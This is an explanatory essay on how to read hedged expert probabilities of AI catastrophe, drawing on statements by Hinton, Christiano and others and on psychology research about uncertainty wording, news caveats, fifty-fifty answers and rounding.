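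This is close to the distinction between uncertainty in the speaker's head and uncertainty in the world, but Ülkümen and colleagues treat the two distinctions as logically independent. In their example, a man called Aaron has a project to finish. One person is "80% sure" that he will finish on time, after imagining him going through the steps. Another thinks there is "an 80% chance", after seeing how often he meets his deadlines. In both cases the uncertain event is in the world.

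The psychologists collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from the New York Times of 2008 and 2009. When a prediction was based on calculation or logic, 94% of the expressions used words such as "chance" or "likely" rather than "sure" or "confident". The share was 79% for predictions based on trends or facts, and 51% for those that were based on intuition or had no stated basis. A reader might conclude that anyone who says "a 10% chance" has calculated something.

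That would be a mistake, because people also choose "chance" when the number is low. In one experiment, 154 students picked whichever of two sentences sounded more natural, "I am __% sure" or "I think there is an __% chance", and then filled in the number. Of the answers at 50% or below, 68% used the "chance" sentence. "I am 10% sure that AI will kill everyone" sounds odd, so people with low figures will tend to say "chance" whatever their figures are based on.

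A better clue is what speakers say they don't know. In the discussion under his post, Christiano said it was unclear how hard AI is to control. For example, he wondered whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, which experiments could help settle. Another participant was mainly unsure how governments and companies would react to the danger. Their reaction is closer to random because it depends on many people's behaviour in situations nobody can foresee.

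The source of the uncertainty affects how a figure should change with new evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is impossible to control, in which case catastrophe is certain, and otherwise she sees no danger. Ben thinks the outcome depends entirely on accidents no one can predict. A decisive experiment on controllability should move Anna to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, but would leave Ben at about 20%.

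### Hinton's two answers

In June 2024 Hinton answered questions at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He said, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%", meaning the existential threat from AI, and did not specify a time period or any conditions. He added that other people think the risk is lower, so he doesn't say this. He said that a figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" was "sort of 10 to 20%".

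The figure above 50% is his *independent impression*, what he would believe from his own reasoning alone. The 10–20% is his *all-things-considered view*, which also takes into account what others believe. Similarly, a doctor may think a shadow on a scan looks like a tumour, but be less confident overall because four colleagues she respects have looked at the same scan and disagree.

Hinton didn't describe a calculation, but a simple one shows how far apart the two figures can be. Suppose his own reasoning gives 55%, four colleagues each say 5%, and he trusts all five judgments equally. The average is

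(55 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 15%

He can then sincerely believe 15% while his own arguments still point to 55%. He may instead give the lower figure in public only to avoid sounding extreme, but he has little reason to understate the risk, since he told a podcast interviewer in 2025 that his main mission is to warn people how dangerous AI could be. His explanation in 2024 was also about what was plausible given other people's opinions, not about how he would come across.

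Which figure a listener should take depends on what else they plan to use. Someone who will consult nobody but Hinton should take the 10–20%, because it includes information about what other experts think. Someone who is combining the views of several experts should take his independent impression, or they will count the other experts twice. In the example above, a listener who averages Hinton's adjusted 15% with the four colleagues' 5% gets

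(15 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 7%

This is less than half of 15%, the average of the five independent impressions. Hinton's own reasoning should have received a fifth of the weight, but it gets only a twenty-fifth because it has been averaged with his colleagues' views twice. If all five people had adjusted to 15% before speaking, the average would be right, but the listener would see perfect agreement among people who had disagreed sharply before adjusting.

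Few speakers say which kind of figure they are giving, and a speaker may not be consistent. In the 2025 interview, Hinton described the same 10–20% as "just gut", based on the idea that people are still the ones building these systems and are "pretty ingenious". He didn't mention averaging anyone's opinions. The words "all things considered" don't show which kind of figure is meant either. In a reply under Christiano's post, "all-things-considered estimates" means that his figures allow for people's efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

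### Wide ranges and refusals

The online table lists 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky (August 2022, for an AI takeover if transformative AI arrives very soon). He thinks estimates outside that range are overconfident, but the range is not an interval around his own estimate. By his standard, 12% and 88% are both acceptable. If his own estimate meets that standard, it falls within the range, but the remark gives no reason to place it at 50%.

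In the discussion of his post, Christiano said he had little sympathy for people who were confident that the risk is real and hard to fix, or for people confident of the opposite. He nevertheless gave a definite estimate, 22%, for an AI takeover.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, also appears in the table at 10–90%, dated 12 July 2023. The entry doesn't specify an event, time horizon or condition, or explain the range. The natural reading is that the range describes his own uncertainty, unlike Karnofsky's, because the table presents it as his p(doom). But Karnofsky's entry looks the same, so a reader would have to find Leike's original words to be sure.

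One sensible way to read a range around a probability is that the speaker expects their estimate to end up somewhere in that range after learning and thinking more. If someone guesses that a table is 150 to 170 cm long, you can check with a tape measure, but no one will ever be able to measure the probability of doom and find that it was 37%. A reader of Christiano's post suggested asking directly how far someone would expect their probabilities to move if they reviewed all the public information and thought really hard.

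On this interpretation, a speaker's current estimate should be the average of the figures they might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. A person who thinks they are equally likely to end up at 10% or 90% should say 50% today. If they think 10% is three times as likely as 90%, they should say 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. A listener who hears only the range can't work out the speaker's current estimate.

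A range can also be wider than it looks. The table lists an undated estimate from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of 99.9% to 99.999999%. The two ends differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but between them the chance of avoiding doom falls from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million.

Another commenter under Christiano's post expressed doubt by leaving part of the total unclassified. They gave 31% to doom (including 24% for an AI takeover), 36% to things going fine, and 33% to outcomes that fit neither category well. If every unclassified outcome turned out to be a catastrophe, the figure for doom would be 64%, so the commenter is committed to a probability between 31% and 64%. A list that printed only "31%" would omit the upper bound.

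Some speakers refuse to give any number. The online table lists Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, at "above 0%" in February 2024, with the comment "Worth researching really carefully". Like "non-zero", "above 0%" rules out almost nothing. The comment and Altman's "big enough to take seriously" rule out more, but how much depends on the speaker's standards. Some people would take even a 0.1% chance of human extinction seriously. Anyone listing estimates should therefore record a refusal as a refusal, with the speaker's words beside it, and not convert it to 0% or 50%.

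### What "arbitrary" concedes

Hinton calls his number a gut feeling, so a sceptic may conclude that it means nothing. In the same 2025 answer he said that "we don't know how to estimate the probabilities", and when his interviewer asked him to bet on who was right, he began, "I simply don't know."

But Hinton then said that the probability was between two views he had just described, both of which he called "extreme". One was that the risk is under 1%, which he mentioned alongside Yann LeCun's belief that people will always stay in control. The other was Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will wipe everyone out. By calling his figure "just gut", Hinton concedes that he has no argument for choosing 10–20% over 5% or 30%, but not that 0.01% would have been just as good an answer.

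Everyday guesses work the same way. Someone who guesses that a stranger across the street is 40 couldn't defend 40 against 38 or 43, but the guess still rules out 10 and 80.

The sceptic is right about speakers who would have been equally happy to say 1% or 90%. Their numbers rule nothing out, and a listener can ignore them. A listener can check for this by offering the speaker a much smaller figure and a much larger one and seeing whether they object. Even a speaker who does rule something out is only reporting a belief. Hinton's answer is evidence that he rejects LeCun's view, but his gut feeling gives other people little reason to reject it too.

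Christiano summarised his views by saying that an AI takeover is a real possibility and not an exotic one, that events will probably move fast once powerful AI exists, and that the world is fairly robust against extinction but less so against other failures. He didn't think his credences added much "except as a way of quantifying that basic stance". The stance already rules out very low figures for takeover, and his doubts about confident people rule out very high ones. The commenter who left a third of the total unassigned noticed that many of their own numbers were close to Christiano's, and guessed that this mostly reflected how uninformative such numbers are. Their takeover estimates of 24% and 22% are therefore weak evidence that the true risk is near either figure.

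### Write down what the figure excludes

Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". His example of saying 33%, 50% or 66% on different days gives a better idea of the spread. It is easiest to see in *odds*, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 33% is about 1 to 2, and 66% is about 2 to 1. His daily variation roughly halves or doubles the odds. For any probability p between 0 and 1, halving and doubling the odds gives

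lower limit = p / (2 − p)

upper limit = 2p / (1 + p)

Halving and doubling the odds gives a range of about 5% to 18% for a figure of 10%, and about 30% to 63% for a figure of 46%. This works better than adding and subtracting a fixed number of percentage points, because subtracting more than 10 points from 10% gives a negative probability.

A reader can write down what a hedged figure excludes in four steps:

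1. Copy the figure with any "more than" or "at least", and note its event, horizon and condition.
2. Look for limits the speaker has set, such as a range, a different answer to the same question on another day, or a value they called too extreme.
3. If the speaker set no limits but hedged the size or stability of the number, halve and double the odds, and mark the result as the reader's own assumption.
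4. Leave a side blank if the speaker's words rule out nothing on that side.

| Statement | Rules out below | Rules out above | Source of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026: AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% | – | his "more than" |
| Hinton, June 2024: existential threat, independent impression | 50% | – | his "more than" |
| Hinton, June 2025: AI wipes out humanity | 1% | near certainty | views he called extreme |
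| Leike, July 2023: event not stated | 10% | 90% | his range, if it describes his own view |
| Christiano, April 2023: humanity spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 30% | 63% | halved and doubled odds |
| Altman, October 2025: "doom" | whatever he considers too small to take seriously | – | his words |

The parts of an estimate that a speaker leaves unstated matter as much as the numbers. Axios wrote in September 2026 that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses 10% that way is saying the risk isn't negligible, but may have no firm view about how high it could be. To find out, you would have to ask whether 40% would surprise them.

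The limits also help a reader tell whether two hedged figures conflict. Christiano put the probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and halving and doubling the odds gives a range of 11% to 33%. Someone who said 30% for the same event might not disagree with him, since he might have said 30% himself on a different day. LeCun's figure for extinction is under 0.01% and Yudkowsky's is over 95%, both far outside that range. Extinction is a slightly different event from the one Christiano estimated, but neither that difference nor his day-to-day variation is likely to explain gaps of that size.

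## See how audiences and reporters take a hedged number

A hedge is useful only if it reaches people and they understand it. If a researcher says "about 10%, but that's my gut feeling", a reporter may drop the second half, or readers may take "about 10%" to mean exactly 10%. Speakers often worry that an audience will notice the hedge and stop trusting them. Psychologists have tested for all of these effects, mostly with sports forecasts, official statistics and health news.

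### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, asked whether people dislike uncertain advice or only advisers who sound unsure of themselves. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people recruited online predicted that day's basketball or baseball games after reading advice about each one. The researchers took the advice from betting markets, so it was always good, but they varied its wording.

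*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes the results for each wording of a prediction. Participants rated both "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" and "About a 57% chance" above the flat prediction "The Chicago Cubs will win the game". They rated "I am X% confident" as highly as the flat prediction, and only "will probably win" lower. But they marked advisers down heavily for opening with "I am not sure but", whether or not the advice that followed was certain.

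In the last two studies, people chose between two advisers. When one gave a flat prediction and the other an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the second adviser if he gave the chance, and 16.2% did if he gave the flat prediction. In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) added a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value) to numerical advice. In all but one of the follow-up studies, participants favored the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with the interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

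People given sports advice objected to an adviser who doubted himself, not to uncertainty about the game, since a forecast of 57% already admits a 43% chance of being wrong. Geoffrey Hinton began one answer about AI risk with "I simply don't know", while Evan Hubinger wrote "I personally think it is >10%". If audiences react as they did to sports advice, they will rate Hubinger's statement more highly, even though neither man has past cases of extinction to work from. A reader who notices that reaction should set it aside.

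### Uncertainty in the speaker or in the world

Løhre and Teigen (2016), in *There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain*, compared wordings that place the uncertainty in the speaker ("I am 70% certain") with wordings that place it in the world ("there is a 60% probability"). For estimates of how long a task would take, participants took the second wording as a sign of a more reliable estimate.

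Løhre and Teigen (2020) later tested the same contrast in statements by leaders. *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* describes an experiment in which 259 people read about leaders choosing between two options, such as two innovation projects. Some leaders said "I am quite uncertain" which was more promising, and others said "It is quite uncertain". Løhre reports that, over a series of such experiments, people judged the "It is" leaders more competent than the "I am" leaders (d = 0.45, with a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.74).

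The *effect size* d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At d = 0.45, about two-thirds of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average. When asked directly, people said leaders should be open about uncertainty, yet they thought less of leaders who admitted it in the first person.

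Claims of certainty are also less credible in the first person, according to *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024). So a reporter who changes "I think it's 10%" to "there is a 10% chance" probably makes the estimate sound more reliable without adding any evidence. Readers can easily undo this by putting "I think" back.

Wording can also affect which reasons come to mind. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described two forecasters, one who called a rise in the oil price "possible" and one who called it "not quite certain". The second phrase conveys a higher probability. But when he asked people to imagine that the price did rise, two-thirds said the forecaster who called it "possible" was more right.

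Teigen and a colleague later tested such phrases by asking people to complete sentences. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because", people write reasons for a rise, such as growing demand. After "It is not quite certain", they tend to write reasons against a rise, such as newly opened oil fields. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" probably makes people think of ways it could happen, while "a 90% chance that it doesn't" probably makes them think of things that would prevent it. The two statements are equivalent, so it's worth reading a figure both ways before reacting to it.

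### Ranges, words and trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version gave only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

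On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop with the range was small and could be due to chance, but the drop with the sentence was fairly large (d = 0.75). One likely reason is that the range limits the error to about 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves people to imagine how wrong the figure might be.

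The researchers then pooled their first four experiments. The table gives the effect of each format as d, compared with stating no uncertainty.

| Effect on | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Adding only "estimated" in one experiment, or "around" in another, did not measurably increase how uncertain people thought the number was. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article saw the unemployment rate given as either "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw the bare 3.9% (d = 0.19), and trusted it just as much. "An estimated 3.9%" had no clear effect.

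Speakers often hedge AI estimates with words like "around". Most people probably hear Yoshua Bengio's "around, like, 20 per cent" as 20%. Hinton's 10–20% should make it clearer that he is unsure, but it may not convey how unsure. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with and couldn't tell whether it was wide or narrow.

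AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from this study that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair summary for unemployment figures and tiger counts, which somebody could in principle check. A probability of AI catastrophe is different, because the usual doubt is whether any good evidence supports it. Van der Bles and colleagues left to future research the question of how people respond when told that the evidence itself is weak. So we can't predict from their results how an audience will take Hinton's remark that his figure is "just gut".

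### When words replace the number

Speakers who distrust percentages often use words instead, but people disagree about what the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tried to solve this with a table that assigns each term a probability range. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review that compares several such tables, lists the IPCC's "likely" as 66–100% and its "very likely" as 90–100%, while NATO's "likely" is 60–90%.

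The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what probabilities they took the panel's words to mean. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises the results. People's numbers matched the panel's table poorly, and showing them the table helped only slightly. The meanings they gave to different words overlapped, and some people put the words in the wrong order. People also took words for high probabilities to mean something lower than the panel intended, and words for low probabilities to mean something higher.

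According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may consistently take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Two such people could argue about whether an AI catastrophe is likely even though they give it the same probability.

Words for small probabilities cause particular trouble when the stakes are high. US intelligence agencies have a table that assigns probability ranges to such words, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) cite its entry for "very unlikely", 5–20%, in *Verbal probabilities*. By that standard, an official who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone could accurately call that outcome "very unlikely". Many listeners would find that reassuring, but would react quite differently to "one in ten". Wintle and colleagues add that people often ignore such tables. Unless a speaker has said what scale they are using,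 it's safest to record their words without assigning a number.

### Whether caveats survive in the news

Some hedges are whole sentences, such as a warning that more research is needed. Journalists may fear that these *caveats* bore or confuse people. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, where 164 people each read nine short health and science stories. Some ended with a general caveat and others with a more specific one.

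On a 0 to 100 scale, a general caveat lowered people's ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points (d = 0.90), and a specific one by about 19 (d = 1.18). Ratings of interest changed by less than half a point. In another experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom judged press releases with caveats just as newsworthy as those without.

Bott and colleagues also tested nonsense caveats, which began with a phrase such as "One caveat to the findings" but then mentioned something that wasn't a limitation. These still made the researchers seem slightly less confident (d = 0.21). A speaker can therefore sound careful by saying "with all the usual caveats" without explaining what is uncertain.

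Caveats are rare even in the press releases that journalists work from. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* examined 428 press releases that made causal claims about correlational research, and only 14% included a warning that the research might not show cause and effect. Of the releases with a warning, 63% led to news coverage, compared with 47% of the rest, so there is no sign that caveats put editors off.

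Many journalists drop a caveat even when the press release includes one. *Claims of causality in health news* describes a randomised trial in which researchers suggested changes to real press releases. When a press release included a caveat about cause and effect, about 20% of news stories did too. Almost no stories included one otherwise.

Social media may then filter out some of the hedging that remains. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score 2.16 million tweets about research for uncertainty. When a person's tweet was one standard deviation more uncertain than usual for them, it got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment, 292 participants were less willing to share uncertain versions of a message than certain ones (d = 0.22) and trusted the uncertain versions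 less (d = 0.39).

Some of that difference may come from emphasis added to the certain versions. In one, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" a benefit, which is stronger than just leaving out a hedge. The effect on sharing is small, but it suggests that people who get their AI estimates from reposts will see somewhat more of the confident ones.

Specialist publications may be a better source. Fiscutean and Rosu counted words that mark scientific uncertainty in news from the start and the declared end of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both general and science-focused outlets used more of these words at the start, and the science-focused outlets used them more often. By the end, only the general outlets had returned to their pre-pandemic level.

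### From ball games to extinction

None of these experiments involved a famous speaker or a claim about human extinction. The sports advisers were anonymous and gave advice on games that finished the same day. Their advice was also good, whereas nobody knows whether a p(doom) estimate is good. Gaertig and Simmons found that people preferred uncertain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher, and most of the AI risk estimates that reach the news are well below 50%.

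People's existing opinions could also affect how they respond to stated uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this with a news story about migration and a national sample of about 1,050 people. Participants with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the statistics less to begin with, but responded to the uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else. The researchers warn that responses may be different for emotional subjects, such as a person's own cancer risk. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, considered it unclear whether such findings applied to statistics about the pandemic, and ran a new experiment with 10,519 people.

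The experiments mostly measured trust, interest and willingness to share, though in the sports studies people followed uncertain advice as often as certain advice. None of these experiments tested whether hearing "about 10%, but that's a guess" changes people's own probability of an AI catastrophe less than hearing "10%" does. Field's small experiment with AI warnings varied the reading material but not the hedge.

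### Hubinger's hedges in the headlines

Hubinger's post gave a minimum probability, a deadline and a reminder that the view was his own, and he followed up by saying that today's models pose a low risk. In September 2026, three outlets handled these hedges differently: CBS News, International Business Times (*Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*) and Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

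| Hedge | CBS News | International Business Times | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum, in the headline | "more than 10%" | "Over 10%" | "More than 10%" |
| His own view, in the headline | "Anthropic researcher says" | "Safety Lead Puts" | "Anthropic safety researcher says" |
| The next decade, in the headline | missing | missing | "in the next 10 years" |
| Low risk from today's models, anywhere in the story | missing | included | missing |

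All three stories kept the minimum, which takes only a word or two. Two headlines left out the deadline, though both stories included it. Two of the three stories left out the follow-up, which was the only hedge in a separate post. Three stories are too few to generalise from, but the pattern fits the research on press releases, where a caveat in its own sentence is easy to leave out.

Each headline also gives a probability that AI "could" kill all humans, which, read literally, is a weaker claim than Hubinger's. He used "could" in one sentence and gave his number in the next, which most naturally reads as a more than 10% chance that it will happen. Someone might be sure that AI could kill everyone and still think there is only a 10% chance that it will.

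People could overlook "more than" even when a report kept it. Under its headline, Tom's Hardware joked that the figure was "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". That treats 10% as Hubinger's estimate, but a number described only as more than 10% could be above or below the football team's odds. A CNN story carried by Scripps News remarked that the numbers people were attaching to extinction "sounded precise", although Hubinger's was only a minimum. This seems similar to what van der Bles and colleagues found for "around" and "estimated", which people read while still taking the number as exact, but they did not test "more than".

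### What critics heard in the figure

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor share this worry. Gold points out that epidemiologists during the pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, while nothing similar exists for AI extinction. He accepts that probabilities can help technical people compare their beliefs, but thinks researchers should warn the public without them.

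Gold gives no evidence for his claim about what people assume, though the experiments offer some indirect support. Participants rated advice more highly when it gave a percentage than when it was stated without qualification, and they found estimates more reliable when the wording presented the probability as a property of the world. Neither result shows that people assume a tested method produced the number.

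Gold's remedy of leaving out the number also has a drawback. Hubinger would then be saying only that AI could kill all humans, and Budescu's results suggest that readers would each supply a different probability, with many choosing one that is too high or too low. A speaker could instead keep the number and say where it comes from, for example "more than 10%, which is my own judgment and not the output of a model". That would answer most of Gold's complaint if reporters included the explanation.

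Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a different objection in the CNN story. She said that scientific claims become like religious arguments unless they are *falsifiable*, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Hubinger's claim is hard to falsify, since humanity's survival to 2036 would barely count against it.

But parts of the reasoning behind a figure can be tested much sooner. Hubinger's worry depends partly on whether researchers find a way to align superintelligence, and experiments on weaker systems are relevant to that. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar distinction in the same story. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", which he considered fine for casual conversation or debate, but for legislation he wanted a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

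### Marketing or understatement

Other people questioned the motive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", International Business Times reported. Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching a stock market listing, and saying that a product might end the world presumably makes it sound powerful. If Hall is right, the probabilities stated in public are probably too high.

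She then urged investors not to put money into a company with such values, which shows how badly this kind of marketing could backfire. Hall also said only that some of it could be marketing, and she offered no evidence that Hubinger's number was inflated.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, claimed the reverse. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If insiders do soften what they say, the probabilities they give in public are probably lower than the ones they believe, and they add some hedges to seem moderate.

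Outsiders can't check private conversations, and Coxon was trying to raise the alarm. But at least one documented case resembles what he described. In 2024, Hinton's estimate of 10–20% was well below his independent impression, although the reason he gave was other people's opinions, not a wish to sound sensible.

A reader can look for either bias by comparing what the same person or company tells different audiences. In its August 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic rated the danger from its models as low but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. That is consistent with Hubinger's follow-up, but it doesn't help check his 10% for bias, because that figure is about future systems. Without a second statement about the same event, a reader has no good reason to adjust a speaker's figure up for modesty or down for marketing.

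## Test for fifty-fifty and other round numbers

When someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, a listener often can't tell whether they mean a precise probability or just that they don't know. People use the number both ways. Someone who says a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads is making a precise claim, and would refuse a bet at odds much worse than evens, but someone who says it's "fifty-fifty" whether a stranger's flight will be late may only mean that they have no idea.

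"Fifty-fifty" said of a coin toss reflects aleatory uncertainty (randomness), while "fifty-fifty" used to mean "I don't know" reflects epistemic uncertainty (missing information). According to *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments*, people facing randomness tend to think about how similar occasions could turn out, while people who lack information tend to weigh what they know.

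Someone who has no idea what will happen could justify saying 50% by treating every outcome as equally likely, but the number this rule gives depends on how they divide up the future. If the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%. If they are "extinction", "permanent dictatorship" and "anything else", each gets a third, so the two catastrophes together get two-thirds. The rule also fails when someone applies it to several dangers at once. Anyone who gave 50% to each of ten unrelated catastrophes would be giving humanity about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding them all.

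### Why people say 50

When psychologists surveyed people about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, far more answered 50 than seemed reasonable, which left a "blip" in the middle of the results. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies in which the blip appeared when people answered open-ended questions with a number of their own and vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. The researchers concluded that some people who say "50" mean "fifty-fifty" as a way of saying they have no idea.

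In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) studied what makes people answer 50 more often, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 more often when asked about the risk to one individual than when asked what percentage of a population would be affected. They also said it more often when they felt they had little control over the event. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers gave more 50s.

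"What's your p(doom)?" is an open-ended question about a single event that hardly anyone feels able to control. The public is therefore likely to answer "50%" too often, without having an estimate in mind. AI researchers are comfortable with numbers, so they probably do this less, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Some people also answer 50% out of habit. Kleinjans and van Soest found that 50% answers persist over time. Allowing for rounding and for *focal answers* (numbers people choose because they are round or familiar) changed some of their conclusions about which social and economic factors shape expectations.

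### Removing the extra 50s

If a survey has already asked an open-ended question, researchers can still try to correct the results. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) devised two correction procedures in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* Each estimates how many people would have said 50 on an explicit numerical scale, then redistributes the excess 50s over other values. After checking the procedures on some of their own data, the researchers applied them to judgments by experts in groundwater pollution, which suggests they thought experts might overuse 50 too.

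A simplified version shows how much difference a correction can make. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and 25 of them say 50%. Judging by how many chose neighbouring values such as 40% and 60%, you would expect only about 5. The other 20 are the excess. If the remaining 80 answers average 12%, the average of all 100 is

(20 × 50% + 80 × 12%) / 100 = 19.6%

If the 20 extra people meant "I don't know", their answers aren't estimates. The average is then 12%, whether we leave those answers out or spread them over the scale in the same proportions as the other 80. The median usually changes less. It moves from between the 50th and 51st lowest answers to between the 40th and 41st, and in a survey full of round numbers these may well be the same value.

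The correction assumes that all 20 people had no view and that, had they formed one, they would have answered much like everyone else. Either part could be wrong:

| What the 20 extra people really thought | Corrected average |
|---|---|
| None had a view, and they would have answered like the other 80 | 12% |
| None had a view, but they would have averaged 30% after some thought | 15.6% |
| Half meant an even chance, and half had no view | 16.2% |
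| All meant an even chance | 19.6% |

The estimate of 5 sincere answers is also shaky. People who believe 46% or 53% often round to 50%, so 50% should get more sincere answers than nearby numbers. If the true number were 15, the excess would be only 10 and the corrected average would be 16.2%. Some people with no view may also have said 10% or 20%, where their answers would not create an obvious spike. *What can we learn from the fifties?* describes researchers as "particularly embarrassed" by the heap of 50s, but claims only that some of those answers are "probably uninformative".

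The correction also cannot identify which individuals had no view. In the example, a 50% answer picked at random has a 20 in 25 chance of meaning "I don't know". Calculating even that chance requires the other 99 answers, which nobody has for a single speaker in an interview.

### Answers that drift towards the middle

People who are unsure may also shift their estimates part of the way towards 50%. Enke and Graeber studied this in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), using online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one kind of task, participants estimated a probability that the researchers could calculate exactly, then said how certain they were that the correct answer lay within a narrow window around their estimate.

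People overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. The less certain they were, the closer their answers were to 50:50, and this pattern held at each step from the most certain quarter of participants to the least certain. When the researchers made the problems more complicated, people became less certain and their answers clustered closer to the middle. Enke and Graeber describe the same kind of compression in people's estimates of stock returns, inflation and the distribution of income.

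A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose an unsure person puts a weight of 0.8 on what the evidence supports and 0.2 on 50%:

stated probability = 0.8 × supported probability + 0.2 × 50%

This person says 11.6% if the evidence supports 2%, and 82% if it supports 90%. They could never say less than 10%, even about something impossible. The weight of 0.8 is invented, but the example shows how an unsure person could end up near 10% when their evidence supports a probability near zero.

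Reversing the formula justifies lowering every informal estimate of AI risk only if the evidence supports a low probability, which is what sceptics and worried researchers disagree about. If the evidence supports a high probability, unsure speakers are understating the danger. Nobody has measured the weight for AI risk, and a reader can't detect drift by counting round numbers because it leaves no spike at 50.

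### How much a round number covers

Listeners normally take round numbers as approximate. If a friend says a town is 50 kilometres away and it turns out to be 48, you wouldn't think he had made a mistake, but you would if he had said 47. The linguist Manfred Krifka says this is partly because speakers prefer round numbers, which are usually simpler to say, when a small difference doesn't matter. In a 2014 paper, Justine Kao and colleagues reported experiments in which people interpreted round prices such as $500 less exactly than precise ones such as $501.

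Some people round more than others. Manski and Molinari, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans that asks about the percent chance of future events. They use a person's other answers to judge how much that person rounds. Someone who has said 20, 50 and 70 seems to round to the nearest ten, so their 50 could mean anything from 45 to 55. Someone who has also said 35 seems to round to the nearest five, which narrows their 50 to between 47.5 and 52.5.

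This method can make people look more precise than they are, as Manski and Molinari acknowledge. A person may give a careful 35% for a question about their own health and a vague 50% for one about the stock market. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (2022), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari found that about half of the respondents rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle, while about 5% did the reverse. They therefore infer each person's rounding separately for different topics and parts of the scale, and replace each answer with a range.

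A reader can also judge how coarsely a speaker rounds by comparing several of the speaker's figures. In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so he seems to think in single percentage points. Geoffrey Hinton's figures of "more than 50%" and "10 to 20%" are all multiples of ten. A 10% from Hinton could easily cover 7% or 13%, but Buterin would probably have given one of those figures if he had meant it.

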